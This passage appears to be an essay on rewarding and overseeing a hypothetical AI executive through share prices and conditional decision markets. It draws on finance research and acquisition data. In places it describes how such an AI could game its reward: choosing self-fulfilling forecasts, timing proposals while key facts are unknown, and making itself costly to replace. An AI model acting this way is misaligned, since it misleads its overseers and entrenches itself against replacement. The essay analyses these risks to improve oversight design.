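Near the cutoff, a mistake can even earn a positive reward. Suppose the board replaces an executive only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $90, and a replacement would add $6 per share. If the shares are worth $91, the executive keeps its job. If it then makes a mistake that lowers their value to $89, traders expect a replacement and the price rises to $95, which gives the executive a $4 reward for making the company worse.

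This gain remains even if the overseer waits for the price to correct itself, unlike the gain from the misleading $5 announcement, because the company really is worth $95 after the replacement. The overseer would have to separate its own contribution from the executive's.

### Why traders may stop investigating

Bond and colleagues assume that traders already know θ, but in a real market someone has to discover it and must expect to profit from doing so. A trader who discovers the $20 mistake before anyone else can borrow shares, sell them at $100 and buy them back after the price falls. If nobody will correct the mistake, the profit is $20 a share, and selling 250,000 shares pays for a $5 million investigation. If traders put the chance of a correction at 90%, the price falls only to $98, and the trader has to sell 2.5 million shares to pay for the same investigation. A chance q of correction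 multiplies both the trader's profit per share and the executive's penalty by 1 − q.

Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017), in *Selloffs, bailouts, and feedback*, find this effect in a model of an authority that watches trading in a company's shares before deciding whether to intervene. Intervention weakens the link between the company's initial condition and its shares' final payoff, so informed investors are reluctant to make large trades when the news is bad, which is when the authority most needs to see them.

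*Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) models risk-averse traders who each have a little information, and a government that supports weak companies and takes something from strong ones. When the government acts on its own evidence, it reduces traders' risk from both good and bad surprises, so they bet more on what they know and the price contains more of their information. When the government relies on the price, traders lose much of this protection, because they can already see the price and an intervention based on it does not reduce the uncertainty they still face.

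For mild corrections, Bond and Goldstein's 2011 paper concludes that the government should commit to giving the price somewhat less weight than seems best at the time, for example by appointing an official who is overconfident in their own judgment. In the paper's calculations, this result held at least while the government offset up to 30% of a company's shortfall. For much larger corrections, such as cancelling a project outright, the effect can reverse, because the government's own errors become the main risk to traders. The 2015 journal version also concludes that limiting reliance on prices is sometimes best.

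The advice also reverses for actions that amplify differences between companies, such as closing weak ones, because relying on the price then makes the price more informative. An overseer might therefore do better to follow prices when moving money from weak divisions to strong ones than when rescuing a weak division.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Central banks have a similar problem with inflation forecasts. Suppose a central bank changes interest rates whenever private forecasters expect inflation to miss its 2% target. If it does this perfectly, every forecast will be 2%, and the forecasts will contain no information about which way rates should move. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that strict targeting of forecasts is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium in which forecasters are rational. Looser rules tied to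 forecasts tend to have many equilibria, so the rule alone doesn't determine what happens. They concluded that the bank needs its own explicit model of the economy, which is close to what Bond and colleagues later found for boards.

American tariff policy in 2025 and 2026 is a plausible example of how a market behaves when no price is consistent with the response it provokes. Investors came to expect that President Trump would withdraw tariff threats when markets fell, and nicknamed the pattern TACO, for "Trump always chickens out". By July 2025 they were so used to it that new threats hardly moved prices. Capital Economics, a research firm quoted in Fortune (2025), called this a "dangerous circularity", because the earlier market fall had been the main reason for the earlier retreat. The economist Arin Dube, quoted in Reason (2026), described a cycle in which traders expect a retreat and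 prices hold, so the president goes further, until traders doubt that he will retreat. Prices then fall, and he retreats. These accounts are commentary, not a test, since nobody knows what he would have done at other prices.

Prices can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a project reaches its profit target, and the overseer will cancel the project if the price falls below 50 cents. If the project goes ahead, it has a 60% chance of success. Ignoring interest, a price of 60 cents matches the expected payout, because the project continues. But a price of zero also matches the expected payout, because the overseer cancels the project and the contract pays nothing.

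A track record wouldn't expose the problem. A market stuck at zero would have a perfect record because every project it priced at zero would fail to pay. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that it is always possible to find forecasts that influence outcomes and still pass demanding statistical tests of validity. An overseer who checks only whether contracts priced at 60 cents pay off 60% of the time will not learn whether the prices helped it choose well.

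Replacing human traders with AI forecasters would not help by itself either. Suppose an overseer scores a forecaster by its squared error, where lower is better. An honest forecast of 60% that a project will succeed has an expected error of 0.24, while a forecast of zero gets the project cancelled and has an error of zero. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a system could learn to choose forecasts this way without anyone training it to influence events, for instance if it searches for the forecast with the best expected score. The paper proposes asking for forecasts conditional on the overseer's response and rewarding forecasters only for beating one another, so that an outcome that is easier for everyone to predict gives none of them an advantage.

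The size of these effects outside companies is uncertain. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that prediction markets influence events most when their prices are public, credible and persistent, and when people are trying to coordinate. Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would leave the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19% before his June debate to roughly 50% the next day. Donors and party officials could see those odds, but they had also seen the debate. Nechepurenko notes that the argument requires an estimate of how much a change in the price changes the outcome, which a price movement alone doesn't provide. The effect of prices on an AI executive's overseer would be easier to study, because the overseer could publish a rule that links its decisions to the price.

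### Remedies

The simplest rule based on price alone would be to replace the executive whenever the shares fall below $90. Bond and colleagues show that an overseer who commits to the best such rule can ensure that an equilibrium exists, but will still make the wrong decision over a range of fundamentals at least as wide as the gain from intervention at the cutoff.

Watching the price of the company's debt as well as its shares helps a moderately informed overseer. Each price rules out a different error, either too much intervention or too little, so only the correct equilibrium is left. This doesn't help a poorly informed overseer. In Bond and Goldstein's model, adding securities can even reduce the total information in prices.

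An overseer can also publish its own assessment before trading starts. In the model of Bond and colleagues, this removes the mistaken equilibria for a moderately informed overseer but again does nothing for a poorly informed one. They add that a bank might give its regulator less access if it knew the regulator would publish its findings. A published assessment could also show an AI executive which of its faults the overseer had missed.

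Other models give different results on disclosure, mostly because they assume different kinds of intervention. Bond and Goldstein find that for mild corrections, publishing the assessment makes prices less informative, while publishing the policy goal makes them more informative. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, finds that policy makers should publish their information when their actions have a large effect on asset values, because uncertainty about the response then discourages trading. Replacing an executive probably has a large enough effect. Siemroth also shows that random trading can sometimes keep a market working when its forecast would otherwise be self-defeating, because the price then doesn't reveal everything and informed traders can still profit from what they know.

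In theory, the most powerful remedy is a contract that pays $1 if the overseer intervenes and nothing otherwise. Suppose the shares trade at $100. If the contract trades at $1, traders expect the overseer to replace the executive, and the company is worth only $80 without a replacement. If the contract trades at zero, the executive is adequate. Bond and colleagues prove that with both prices, the overseer acts correctly in the only equilibrium, however poor its own information. Outsiders must be able to verify the intervention, so the contract suits a dismissal better than a private conversation with the executive.

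*An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested regulators who act on a share's price, using 424 students in 34 laboratory sessions. In each market, ten students traded a share with an underlying value between $2 and $8, which they knew to within 60 cents. Three others played the regulator. They saw the median price and earned $10 in laboratory money for intervening only when the value was below $5. Intervention added $2 to the share's value. When the underlying value was within about 60 cents of $5, the regulators were wrong 34% of the time if it was below $5 and 50% of the time if it was above.

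Adding a contract on the intervention roughly halved the pricing errors below the cutoff, and the regulators made fewer wrong decisions over most of the range. But just above the cutoff, where they had done worst, the contract traded at 52 cents on average, which gave them almost no information. They were wrong there as often as before, although theory had predicted no errors.

The experiment also produced self-fulfilling prices. In some sessions, a median price below $5 automatically triggered an intervention that reduced the share's value by $2. A share worth $5.50 without intervention could then trade at $5.50 if traders expected no intervention, or at $3.50 if they expected one, and either expectation would prove correct. When the value was just above $5, needless interventions occurred 67% of the time. Students trading for under two minutes is very different from a stock market, but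 the researchers could count the mistakes because they knew every share's true value, which nobody knows for a real company.

A contract on the intervention could also correct the AI executive's reward. The overseer can reward changes in P − Q × U instead of changes in P, where Q is the contract's price and U is the value of replacing the executive. After the $20 mistake, if traders are certain of a correction, this gives 100 − 1 × 20 = $80, so the executive bears the full loss. Someone still has to estimate U before the replacement happens. A market in the company's shares conditional on the board keeping the executive would give the $80 price directly, provided that selection bias didn't distort it.

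## What a conditional price says about a decision

If trades in a company's shares count only when the board keeps its executive, the price leaves out the value of the board replacing the executive, so in principle it reflects the full cost of the executive's mistakes. But the price is distorted in another way, because it estimates what the shares will be worth in the futures where the board keeps the executive, and boards don't make that decision at random.

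### Hanson's market for removing a chief executive

In 1996, Hanson proposed in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* that every listed company should have a second market in its own shares. The operator would cancel all trades in that market unless the chief executive stepped down within a year. Buyers would get the shares only if the executive left, so they should offer what they expect the shares to be worth under a successor. If that price stays well above the ordinary share price, the board has a clear signal from informed traders that the executive should leave, but there is no signal if nobody trades.

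Hanson hoped boards would find this harder to dismiss than other complaints. Executives excuse poor results by saying their company is different, and they answer unhappy shareholders by pointing out that no single shareholder has much reason to study the company. Neither excuse works well against people who have bet money on the outcome, and directors who ignored the price might fear a lawsuit.

The ordinary share price already includes some chance that the executive will leave. Suppose traders put that chance at 20%, and the shares trade at $110 in the "remove" market and $102 in the ordinary one. The value if the executive stays must then be $100, because 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 100 = 102. Comparing the remove price with the ordinary price gives a gap of $8 when the real gap is $10, and the error grows as departure becomes more likely. A second conditional market, for the case where the executive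 stays, would give the $100 directly. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) reports that Hanson wanted to run markets like these for the Fortune 500 and guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million.

The design needs few changes for an AI executive. The overseer could open one market in the company's shares conditional on keeping the current system, and another conditional on replacing it with a named alternative, such as an earlier version or a human manager. The overseer would replace the system if the price in the second market were clearly higher. The first price minus the second could also serve as the AI executive's reward. For a single decision, such as whether to build a factory, the reward would again be the gap between the two conditional prices. All of these uses require the gap to measure the decision's causal effect.

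### How a helpful removal can get a low price

Let V be the value of a share some time after the decision. The share price conditional on removal estimates E[V | removed], the average of V over the futures in which the board removes the executive. The board needs to know the average of V if it removed the executive whatever else happened, written E[V | do(remove)] in causal inference. The two averages can differ whenever the board's choice is related to something else that affects V, such as bad news.

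Suppose a company has 100 equally likely futures, with bad news in 20 and good news in the other 80. Under its current executive, a share is worth $100 after good news and $60 after bad news. Replacing the executive would add $5 to the share's value in either case. Bad news makes the board more likely to replace the executive, so it does so in 16 of the 20 bad futures but only 4 of the 80 good ones.

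| News | Board's choice | Futures out of 100 | Value of a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | 76 | $100 |
| Good | Remove | 4 | $105 |
| Bad | Keep | 4 | $60 |
| Bad | Remove | 16 | $65 |

Traders who know all this but haven't heard the news yet will pay (4 × 105 + 16 × 65) / 20 = $73 in the remove market and (76 × 100 + 4 × 60) / 80 = $98 in the keep market. Judging by these prices, removal would seem to cost $25 a share, although it always adds $5. The $30 discrepancy arises because removal usually comes with bad news. The ordinary share price would be $93, so Hanson's original comparison would also wrongly count against removal.

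Everyone in this example is acting rationally. If the board always removed the executive, a share would be worth $97 on average, but a trader who paid $97 in the remove market would lose $24 on average. An AI executive whose reward was the keep price minus the remove price would earn $25 a share, even though it is $5 a share worse than its replacement.

The same problem affects a test Hanson suggested in 2014, which would have compared the performance of companies that did what the markets favoured with that of companies that didn't. Boards might be more willing to follow the market in good times, or less, and either would affect the result. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, argued more generally that conditional markets estimate probabilities that aren't causal, and used an invented American election to show how this could lead a futarchy to choose wrongly.

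### The two coins

The board in the example decides for itself. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight used a case with two coins to argue that the problem would remain even if the board promised to do whatever the prices favoured.

Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads and a 41% chance that it is always tails. People trade contracts on both. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bought the other coin's contracts. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. But if traders are likely to find out which way coin B lands before trading ends, coin B's contracts are the better purchase. If it is always heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the buyer will collect $1. If it is always tails,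 its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey then set up this market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, and arranged to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. Everyone knew that coin A had the better chance of heads, but they still took coin B to about 90%. This is roughly what theory predicts. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), allows for a small chance α that the market picks the wrong coin even after the reveal. Coin B's fair price before the reveal is then:

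U = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

At α = 10% this is 93 cents, and it approaches $1 as α shrinks.

The test didn't produce a bad decision, because the prices were right once coin B's nature was public. But it showed that conditional prices can be badly wrong a day before a decision, even when everyone knows the odds. An overseer who acts only on the closing prices could tolerate that error, but using the earlier price gap as a reward would mean training the AI on an error of about 30 cents in the dollar.

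Dynomight's other version produces an error that lasts until the close. Every day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading immediately, a 2 reveals whether coin B always lands heads, and any other number does nothing, so trading is equally likely to end before or after the reveal. Suppose coin B is trading above coin A. Half the time, trading ends first and the organiser flips coin B without knowing what it is. In the other half, the organiser flips coin B only if it always lands heads. Out of 100 runs, coin B's contracts count in 79.5 and pay in 59, so they are worth 74 cents each. Coin A's are worth 60 cents. So whenever trading ends before the reveal, the organiser picks the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same arithmetic coin B would still trade above coin A if its chance of being always heads were as low as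 43%.

Hanson accepts that both games produce badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set the prices but before somebody decides. To prevent this, an overseer could announce exactly when it will decide, so that traders know no further news will affect the choice, and let people who know what it knows trade in the market. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, the overseer could hold a new market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In the coin game, a contract on flipping coin B today would count today or not at all, so later news couldn't affect whether it counted.

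In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't contain. He illustrates this with a company whose values with and without its chief executive are the coordinates of a point inside an oval. Traders know only the oval, while the board knows the exact point. In the worst case, the conditional price is higher if the executive stays, even though the traders' information implies that the board should remove the executive. Hanson tried many other ovals and concluded that the problem is rare.

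That conclusion depends on how the board behaves. Hanson assumes a board that always takes the better option, while the $73 price assumes one that waits for bad news before making a change that would have helped even without it. The second kind of board seems at least as realistic, especially as dismissing an executive has personal downsides for directors.

Hanson's remedies are also harder to apply to an AI executive's own decisions. The AI executive has the most private information, but if it could trade, it could move the price that determines its reward. The overseer's staff could trade instead, though insider-trading law might forbid it. They would need to know what the AI executive knows, which is difficult if it is more capable than they are.

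A reader of Dynomight's post offered a different defence, arguing that the refund encourages people to overpay for an option only while it is unlikely to win. Once their bids might make it win, they risk getting no refund. A losing option's price might therefore be wrong even though the winner is still the best choice. This would be good enough for an overseer who only needs to choose an option, but not for one who rewards the AI executive according to the gap between the winning and losing options' prices, because an error in the losing price changes the gap.

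### Can traders create the bias themselves?

A later post, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias would be normal even if prices made every decision and nobody had inside information. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The bull would do slightly more harm than good. But traders might believe that a market would approve it only when the economy was strong. "Approve" contracts would then be worth more because they would count mainly in good times, so the market would approve the bull.

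A company's version might be a lavish headquarters that wastes $1 a share. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and a share is worth $120 in good times and $80 in bad. Traders believe the market will approve the headquarters 75% of the time in good times and 25% of the time in bad. The approve price is then 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 − 1 = $109, and the reject price is 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 80 = $90. The approve price is $19 higher, so the market approves the wasteful headquarters. The same bias could lead the market to reject a sensible cost-cutting plan because traders see its approval as a sign of trouble.

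The post predicts that such shared beliefs, which it calls superstitions, will last because a trader who ignored them would lose money. It also predicts that the bias will be greatest when traders know least about the state of the world, which is when a market's ability to combine their information would be most useful. The post calls futarchy parasitic because traders profit from betting on good and bad times while the organisation is harmed by the bad decisions.

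The weak point is the 75%, because the post assumes that approval goes with good times and then works out what would follow. If approve contracts were worth more in bad times as well, the market would always approve the headquarters, and traders could learn nothing from approval. And if the closing prices alone determine the decision, everyone who sees those prices already knows whatever the decision could reveal. This is the main reply to the post, and it follows from Hanson's rule. The bias arises only if the outcome stays uncertain until after people have traded.

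That can easily happen when the decision depends on an average price over several days. Blockchain projects have adopted forms of futarchy, and Optimism has tried it on grants. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post about such systems, describes a proposal to spend $600,000 on a marketing campaign. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if it includes a valuable partnership, which has a 20% chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise. On average the proposal loses $280,000, but the proposer pays almost nothing if it fails to pass. If the news about the partnership comes out during trading, the proposal will pass mainly when the news is good, so even the early "pass" price mostly reflects the version with the partnership.

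An AI executive would have many opportunities to do this, because it would choose when to submit a proposal and when to settle the details. If the gap between conditional prices were its reward, training could teach it to propose projects while the most important fact about them was still unknown, which it could do without saying anything false.

The post also describes a case where the prices are causally correct and still reward the wrong thing. A firm that provides trading services asks for a $500,000 grant in return for work worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its services otherwise. The grant would lower the token's value from $1.00 to 99 cents, but the withdrawal would lower it to 96.5 cents, so the grant passes. An AI executive could similarly make itself expensive to replace by building systems that only it can run or keeping records that nobody else can use. The price conditional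 on replacing it would then fall, and its reward would rise. One reader replied that traders who saw an organisation give in once would expect further demands, and would mark its token down by far more than the first payment. If so, a company's share price would fall if its board gave in to the AI executive, but the executive would still be expensive to replace.

There is little evidence from real organisations. The parasitism post cites Ford, which ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Contracts trading at low and middling prices were heavily overpriced. The post suggests that traders treated a decision to test a feature as evidence of its merit. But the researchers who studied these markets later learned that Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those contracts rather than settling them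 at zero. The apparent overpricing may therefore come partly from how the researchers recorded the results.

### Giving every option a chance

Economists and computer scientists have also studied whether traders have any reason to be honest about an option that the overseer may not take. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two software developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing, since B's forecast was already right and nobody can check A's. But if the expert also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast. The expert loses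 nothing by lying about B because the manager cancels B's market.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no ordinary payment formula can prevent this when several experts forecast in turn and the manager always picks the option that looks best. With only one expert, a formula can at least reward the expert for honestly naming the best option.

Chen and colleagues found a solution by letting chance into the decision. Let d(a) be the probability that the manager takes option a after seeing the final forecasts. Let s be a payment that would make honesty optimal in an ordinary prediction market. If the manager takes option a, each expert receives:

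payment = s / d(a)

Before the decision, the expert has probability d(a) of receiving this payment, so the expected payment is d(a) × s / d(a) = s. The expert therefore expects the same payment for improving A's forecast however likely the manager is to hire A, and has no reason to push the manager towards either developer. Lying about B now costs the expert as much, on average, as it would in an ordinary market.

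Chen and colleagues also proved that a payment formula can guarantee honest reports only if the manager has some chance of choosing each option. If the manager will never take an option, two experts who disagree only about that option will get the same payment for any given report, so no formula can make both strictly prefer to report their own belief. Dynomight later reached a similar result, that no payout formula can guarantee honest bids if the organiser cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. The proof by Chen and colleagues covers a single report by an expert who cares only about average winnings. An expert who trades repeatedly may still mislead others early and profit from their mistakes later.

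If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, payments on it are 100 times their normal size. Research that would earn a trader $1,000 in an ordinary market instead earns $100,000 once in every 100 decisions, on average, and nothing the rest of the time. A mistake that would normally cost $1,000 costs $100,000 when the option is chosen, so the trader has to show in advance that they can pay it. An organiser who subsidises the market and could normally lose $50,000 on an option needs $5 million in reserve. The smallest chance the organiser can set is the largest normal payment divided by the budget, so with the same $50,000 at risk, a budget of $1 million would require a chance of at least 5%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the method to ordinary buying and selling of contracts, with the same expected payoffs. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision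 Markets* (2023) looks for an alternative because the payments are large and variable and the overseer must sometimes choose badly.

The average cost of a 1% chance of choosing wrongly depends on the decision. It is $850,000 when the overseer should approve a project worth $85 million, and $25 million when it should remove the executive whose departure would add $5 to each of 500 million shares. If one option would destroy a $50 billion company, a 1% chance of taking it costs $500 million on average, which no sensible board would accept. The overseer can leave ruinous options off the list, but then the market provides no reliable information about them.

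The overseer also has to follow the random draw when it selects the unlikely option. Chen and colleagues admit that doing so is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager who can see which developer is faster. If traders expect the manager to ignore the draw, they lose their incentive to be honest. An outside party could run the draw and enforce the result, though a board may struggle to explain to shareholders why it dismissed a good executive by lottery.

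In a later article, Chen, Kash and colleagues discuss asking a single expert only for a recommendation, instead of forecasts for every action. This requires the expert to want the same result as the decision maker. An AI executive that recommends its own projects is in roughly the expert's position, and getting it to want the right result is the problem the reward signal was meant to solve.

### Cheaper kinds of chance

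Hanson has suggested variants that may cost less. In one, from *Decision Selection Bias*, the overseer rolls two dice and, if both show one (a 1-in-36 chance), decides by coin flip. Prices from trades that count only in those cases estimate the decision's effect, because the coin flip doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. For the executive in the earlier example, these prices would be $97 for removal and $92 for keeping.

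But traders have little reason to do research when their trades count so rarely. The trader who needed about 29 million shares to pay for assessing the 17-cent project would need about 2.9 billion if trades counted only 1% of the time and payments stayed at their normal size. That is nearly six times as many shares as the company has.

False bids also cost little on average when markets rarely settle. The parasitism post describes a hypothetical bad contractor that bids up the price of its own proposal. The market settles on the proposal only 0.5% of the time, but the overseer follows the highest price in most other cases, so the contractor wins 79% of the time. It could risk about 158 times the value of the contract and still expect to profit. Multiplying the payments by 200, as Chen and colleagues would, removes this advantage because it restores the normal average cost of a false bid.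 But honest traders would then need 200 times as much money to back their bets. One reader of the post proposed that traders buy claims that pay $1 only if the draw happens, at about half a cent each, and use them as security. Whoever sold the claims would need to spread the risk over many markets.

Hanson's least risky suggestion is to reject at random 5% of the proposals that the market has accepted, since it is usually safer to skip a good change than to make a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but to leave some bias in the estimates of what happens with it. A reader asked whether the market would have to count only the random rejections, and the arithmetic suggests it would. If the market accepts 50 out of 100 proposals, it rejects the other 50 in the ordinary way and only two or three more are rejected at random, so the reject price still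 mostly reflects the ordinary rejections. The parasitism post makes a similar calculation for an overseer who decides some cases by coin flip. If the overseer does this in 5% of cases, the wasteful headquarters wins by $18 instead of $19. The headquarters loses only if the overseer flips a coin in more than 95% of cases.

### When the price only rewards

An overseer can avoid much of this by rewarding an AI executive with the change in the ordinary share price after a decision. There is no market for the rejected option, and nobody cancels any trades. Someone who buys after the announcement keeps the shares whatever happens next, so the proof that every option needs a chance of being chosen doesn't apply.

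A decision can still reveal what the AI executive knows. Suppose it closes a factory because it has seen private figures showing weak demand. The closure adds $2 a share compared with keeping the factory open, but the weak demand makes the company worth $6 a share less than traders thought. When traders hear of the closure and work out the reason, the price falls by $4, and the AI executive is punished for a good decision.

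Whether this does any harm depends on the AI executive's optimisation horizon. If it had kept the factory open, the price would have stayed the same at first and fallen by $6 when the figures came out. An executive whose reward covers both dates loses $4 by closing the factory and $6 by keeping it open, ignoring discounting, so it learns to close it. If its reward stops before the figures come out, it loses $4 by closing the factory and nothing by keeping it open, so it will learn to avoid decisions that reveal bad news and to favour ones that reveal good news, such as building a lavish headquarters.

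The overseer can reduce this bias by publishing the demand figures first, waiting for the price to fall by $6, and rewarding only the change that follows the decision. If traders then put the chance of a closure at 75%, they will add $1.50 to the price in advance, and the closure will add only 50 cents. But keeping the factory open would remove that $1.50, so the difference between the two choices is still the correct $2. This works only if the overseer knows what to publish. Developers can record every document an AI executive reads, which is more than a board can do with a human, but they may not recognise which of the AI's conclusions matter.

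If the reward is instead the gap between two conditional prices, the same problem returns, because the AI executive decides after seeing the prices and may use information that traders don't have. The overseer would then need some decisions to be made at random, which is more suitable in training than in a boardroom. Suppose an AI executive makes 1,000 small decisions, and the wrong choice costs $100,000 on average. Making the wrong choice 1% of the time would cost about $1 million in total, which a large company could treat as a training expense. The decision to replace the AI executive comes up far less often and costs far more to get wrong, so randomizing it would be the hardest to justify.

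## Company records on whether share prices judge single decisions well

The good project in the running example should lift the share price from $100.00 to $100.17. But a typical share rises or falls by about 2% on an ordinary day, even after subtracting the movement of the whole market, so the 17-cent gain is added to a random change of around $2. The price would still fall on the day of the decision about 47% of the time.

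Even a perfectly efficient market would produce many of those swings, because a lawsuit or a rival's new product can change what a company is worth. The swings are still noise in the AI executive's reward, because its decision didn't cause them.

### How many decisions it takes

Averaging helps, but slowly. If an AI executive makes n decisions like this one on separate days, the average reaction has a standard error (the typical gap between the average and the true effect) of 2% divided by √n. Researchers usually want an effect to be about two standard errors from zero before they believe it:

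0.17 = 2 × 2/√n, so n = (4/0.17)² ≈ 550

An AI executive that made one such decision every trading day would need more than two years to reach that number, and the result would show only that decisions of this kind are good on average.

The number of repetitions needed falls with the square of the decision's size. A decision worth $1 billion, or 2% of the $50 billion company, needs only four repetitions, while one worth $8.5 million needs about 55,000. A longer measuring period also adds noise. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, measured share prices for three days after patent grants, to give traders time to absorb the news. The standard deviation of those three-day returns was 3.92%, or about 2.3% a day. Using the three-day figure would raise the 550 repetitions to about 2,100.

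Unlike a board with a human executive, developers of an AI executive could have copies of it run many companies and pool what the copies learn. With 550 companies, they could collect as much data in a day as one company supplies in two years. Pooling would average out noise unrelated to the decisions, but it would not remove a consistent bias.

### Reactions to 47,000 acquisitions

Acquisitions offer the best evidence on how well share prices judge single decisions, because they are often large and companies announce them on a known date. *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2020) compares the market's first reaction with later results for 47,543 acquisitions that listed American companies announced between 1980 and 2018. The Journal of Finance published the study in 2026, with Ruidi Huang as a fourth author.

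The reaction is the buyer's abnormal return over three days, from the day before the announcement to the day after. Of the finance articles in three leading journals that measured the value created by acquisitions, 92% used it.

Nobody can directly observe how much value a deal created, so the study used four substitutes. One was whether the buyer later wrote off goodwill, which is the part of the purchase price above the fair value of the target's identifiable assets. A buyer has to write it down when the purchase turns out to be worth less than it paid. Ben-David and colleagues traced these write-offs by hand for 6,128 deals and found a large one within five years in 14.8% of them. The average write-off was 57% of the purchase price. Two more measures compared the buyer's return on assets (profit as a share of assets) with its industry's and its own past return, over the first three years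 and over years four to six. The fourth was whether the buyer completed the deal or withdrew.

Write-offs and the two profit measures were positively correlated with one another, at 0.13 to 0.67. The market's reaction was almost uncorrelated with each of the four outcomes, at −0.01 to 0.02. Measuring the reaction over eleven days didn't strengthen the relation, and neither did adding the reaction of the target's own shares. The researchers then searched 22,298 combinations of deal and company features for a group in which the reaction predicted write-offs. Only 59 showed a significant relation in the right direction in both halves of the period.

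The reaction did slightly better over short periods. It had a tiny but detectable link with write-offs in the first year and with profits in the first two years. The link faded over the longer periods for which an overseer would want a price.

Deal outcomes were slightly predictable from facts that were public at the announcement, such as the buyer's size and debt, the relative size of the target, and whether the buyer paid in cash or shares. The researchers fitted a basic statistical model using these facts to earlier deals and tested it on later ones. It explained about 3% of the variation in write-offs and 4% of the variation in profits, while the market's reaction explained none.

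The model's success is weaker evidence against the market than it first appears. A buyer's size and debt were public before the deal, so an efficient share price would already have reflected them and would not have moved again because of them at the announcement. The shares' later returns are better evidence. Ben-David and colleagues used deals from before 2000 to predict which buyers would withdraw, then looked at deals completed after 2001. Over five years, buyers in the 30% of deals that seemed most likely to fail lost 12% relative to similar companies, while buyers in the 30% that seemed safest gained 1%. In an efficient market, public facts would not have predicted such a difference.

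### Why the reaction misses the deal

Two Microsoft purchases show how hard it is to judge a single decision by the share price. When Microsoft announced that it was buying the games company Activision Blizzard for $68 billion, its shares had an abnormal return of 2.42%, which implies that the deal created about $55 billion of value. When it announced its $160 million purchase of CyberX two years earlier, the abnormal return was 2.25%, which, taken literally, means traders thought the deal had created $33.5 billion of value.

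The researchers repeated this check on 140 acquisitions by the networking company Cisco. They called a share-price reaction plausible if the implied gain or loss was no bigger than the price paid for the target. A buyer can't normally lose more than it paid, and a larger gain would mean that the sellers had accepted less than half of what their company was worth. The reaction fell outside those limits for 91% of Cisco's deals, compared with about 27% of deals across all companies.

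According to the study, traders learn about the whole buyer from an acquisition. A company may buy a rival because its own research has failed, or because a new chief executive has a plan that nobody knew about. When the buyer is hundreds of times larger than its target, even a small change in traders' view of the whole company affects its share price more than their view of the deal. The same thing happened with the factory closure in the previous section, where a good decision lowered the price because it revealed weak demand.

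Deals that buyers later withdrew support this explanation. When traders had disliked a deal, the shares rose on its withdrawal only 53% of the time, and when they had liked it, the shares fell only 55% of the time. If the first reaction had been a judgment of the deal, cancelling the deal should have reversed that reaction more often.

Ben-David and colleagues also found that the dollar size of the reaction depended 6 to 13 times more on the size of the buyer than on the size of the deal. Even when the two companies were about equally large, the deal accounted for only around half of the reaction. But ordinary daily noise would produce much the same pattern, because a 2% swing is worth more dollars in a larger company. Microsoft's 2.25% move over three days is well within the range of swings that happen without an announcement. The Cisco and Microsoft examples therefore show that the reaction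 isn't a measure of the deal, but they don't show whether the rest of it is news about the buyer or noise.

### Whether more data would fix it

If noise were the only problem, the average reaction to a type of deal should still match how that type turns out.

Averaging share-price reactions over many deals reduces noise but doesn't make them a reliable guide to how the deals turn out. One study sorted acquisitions into 16 groups by four features: whether the buyer paid only in cash, whether the target was a listed company, how large the buyer was, and how large the target was relative to the buyer. The groups' mean reactions ranged from −2.6% to +2.8%. An average group had about 1,800 deals, so noise would shift its mean by only about 0.16 percentage points. The group that traders liked most consisted of small buyers making relatively large purchases of private companies, not paid for entirely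 in cash. Only 75% of those deals avoided a large write-off, the lowest rate of all 16 groups, and the buyers' profits were below average. The group that traders liked least had slightly better profits than average.

An AI executive trained on share-price reactions across thousands of companies would thus learn to buy private businesses that are large relative to its own company, and the records suggest that this would often be a mistake. The traders may still be right, because a gamble that often fails can be worth taking if the successes are large enough. A write-off rate doesn't show whether they are, and average profits over a few years may miss later successes.

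Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the study, but earlier work suggests possible objections. Two papers from 1992 found that share-price reactions to acquisitions predicted their results. One studied 42 large acquisitions, and the other compared 37 targets that buyers later resold at a loss with 71 that they resold at a gain. Both samples are far smaller than the study's 47,000 deals.

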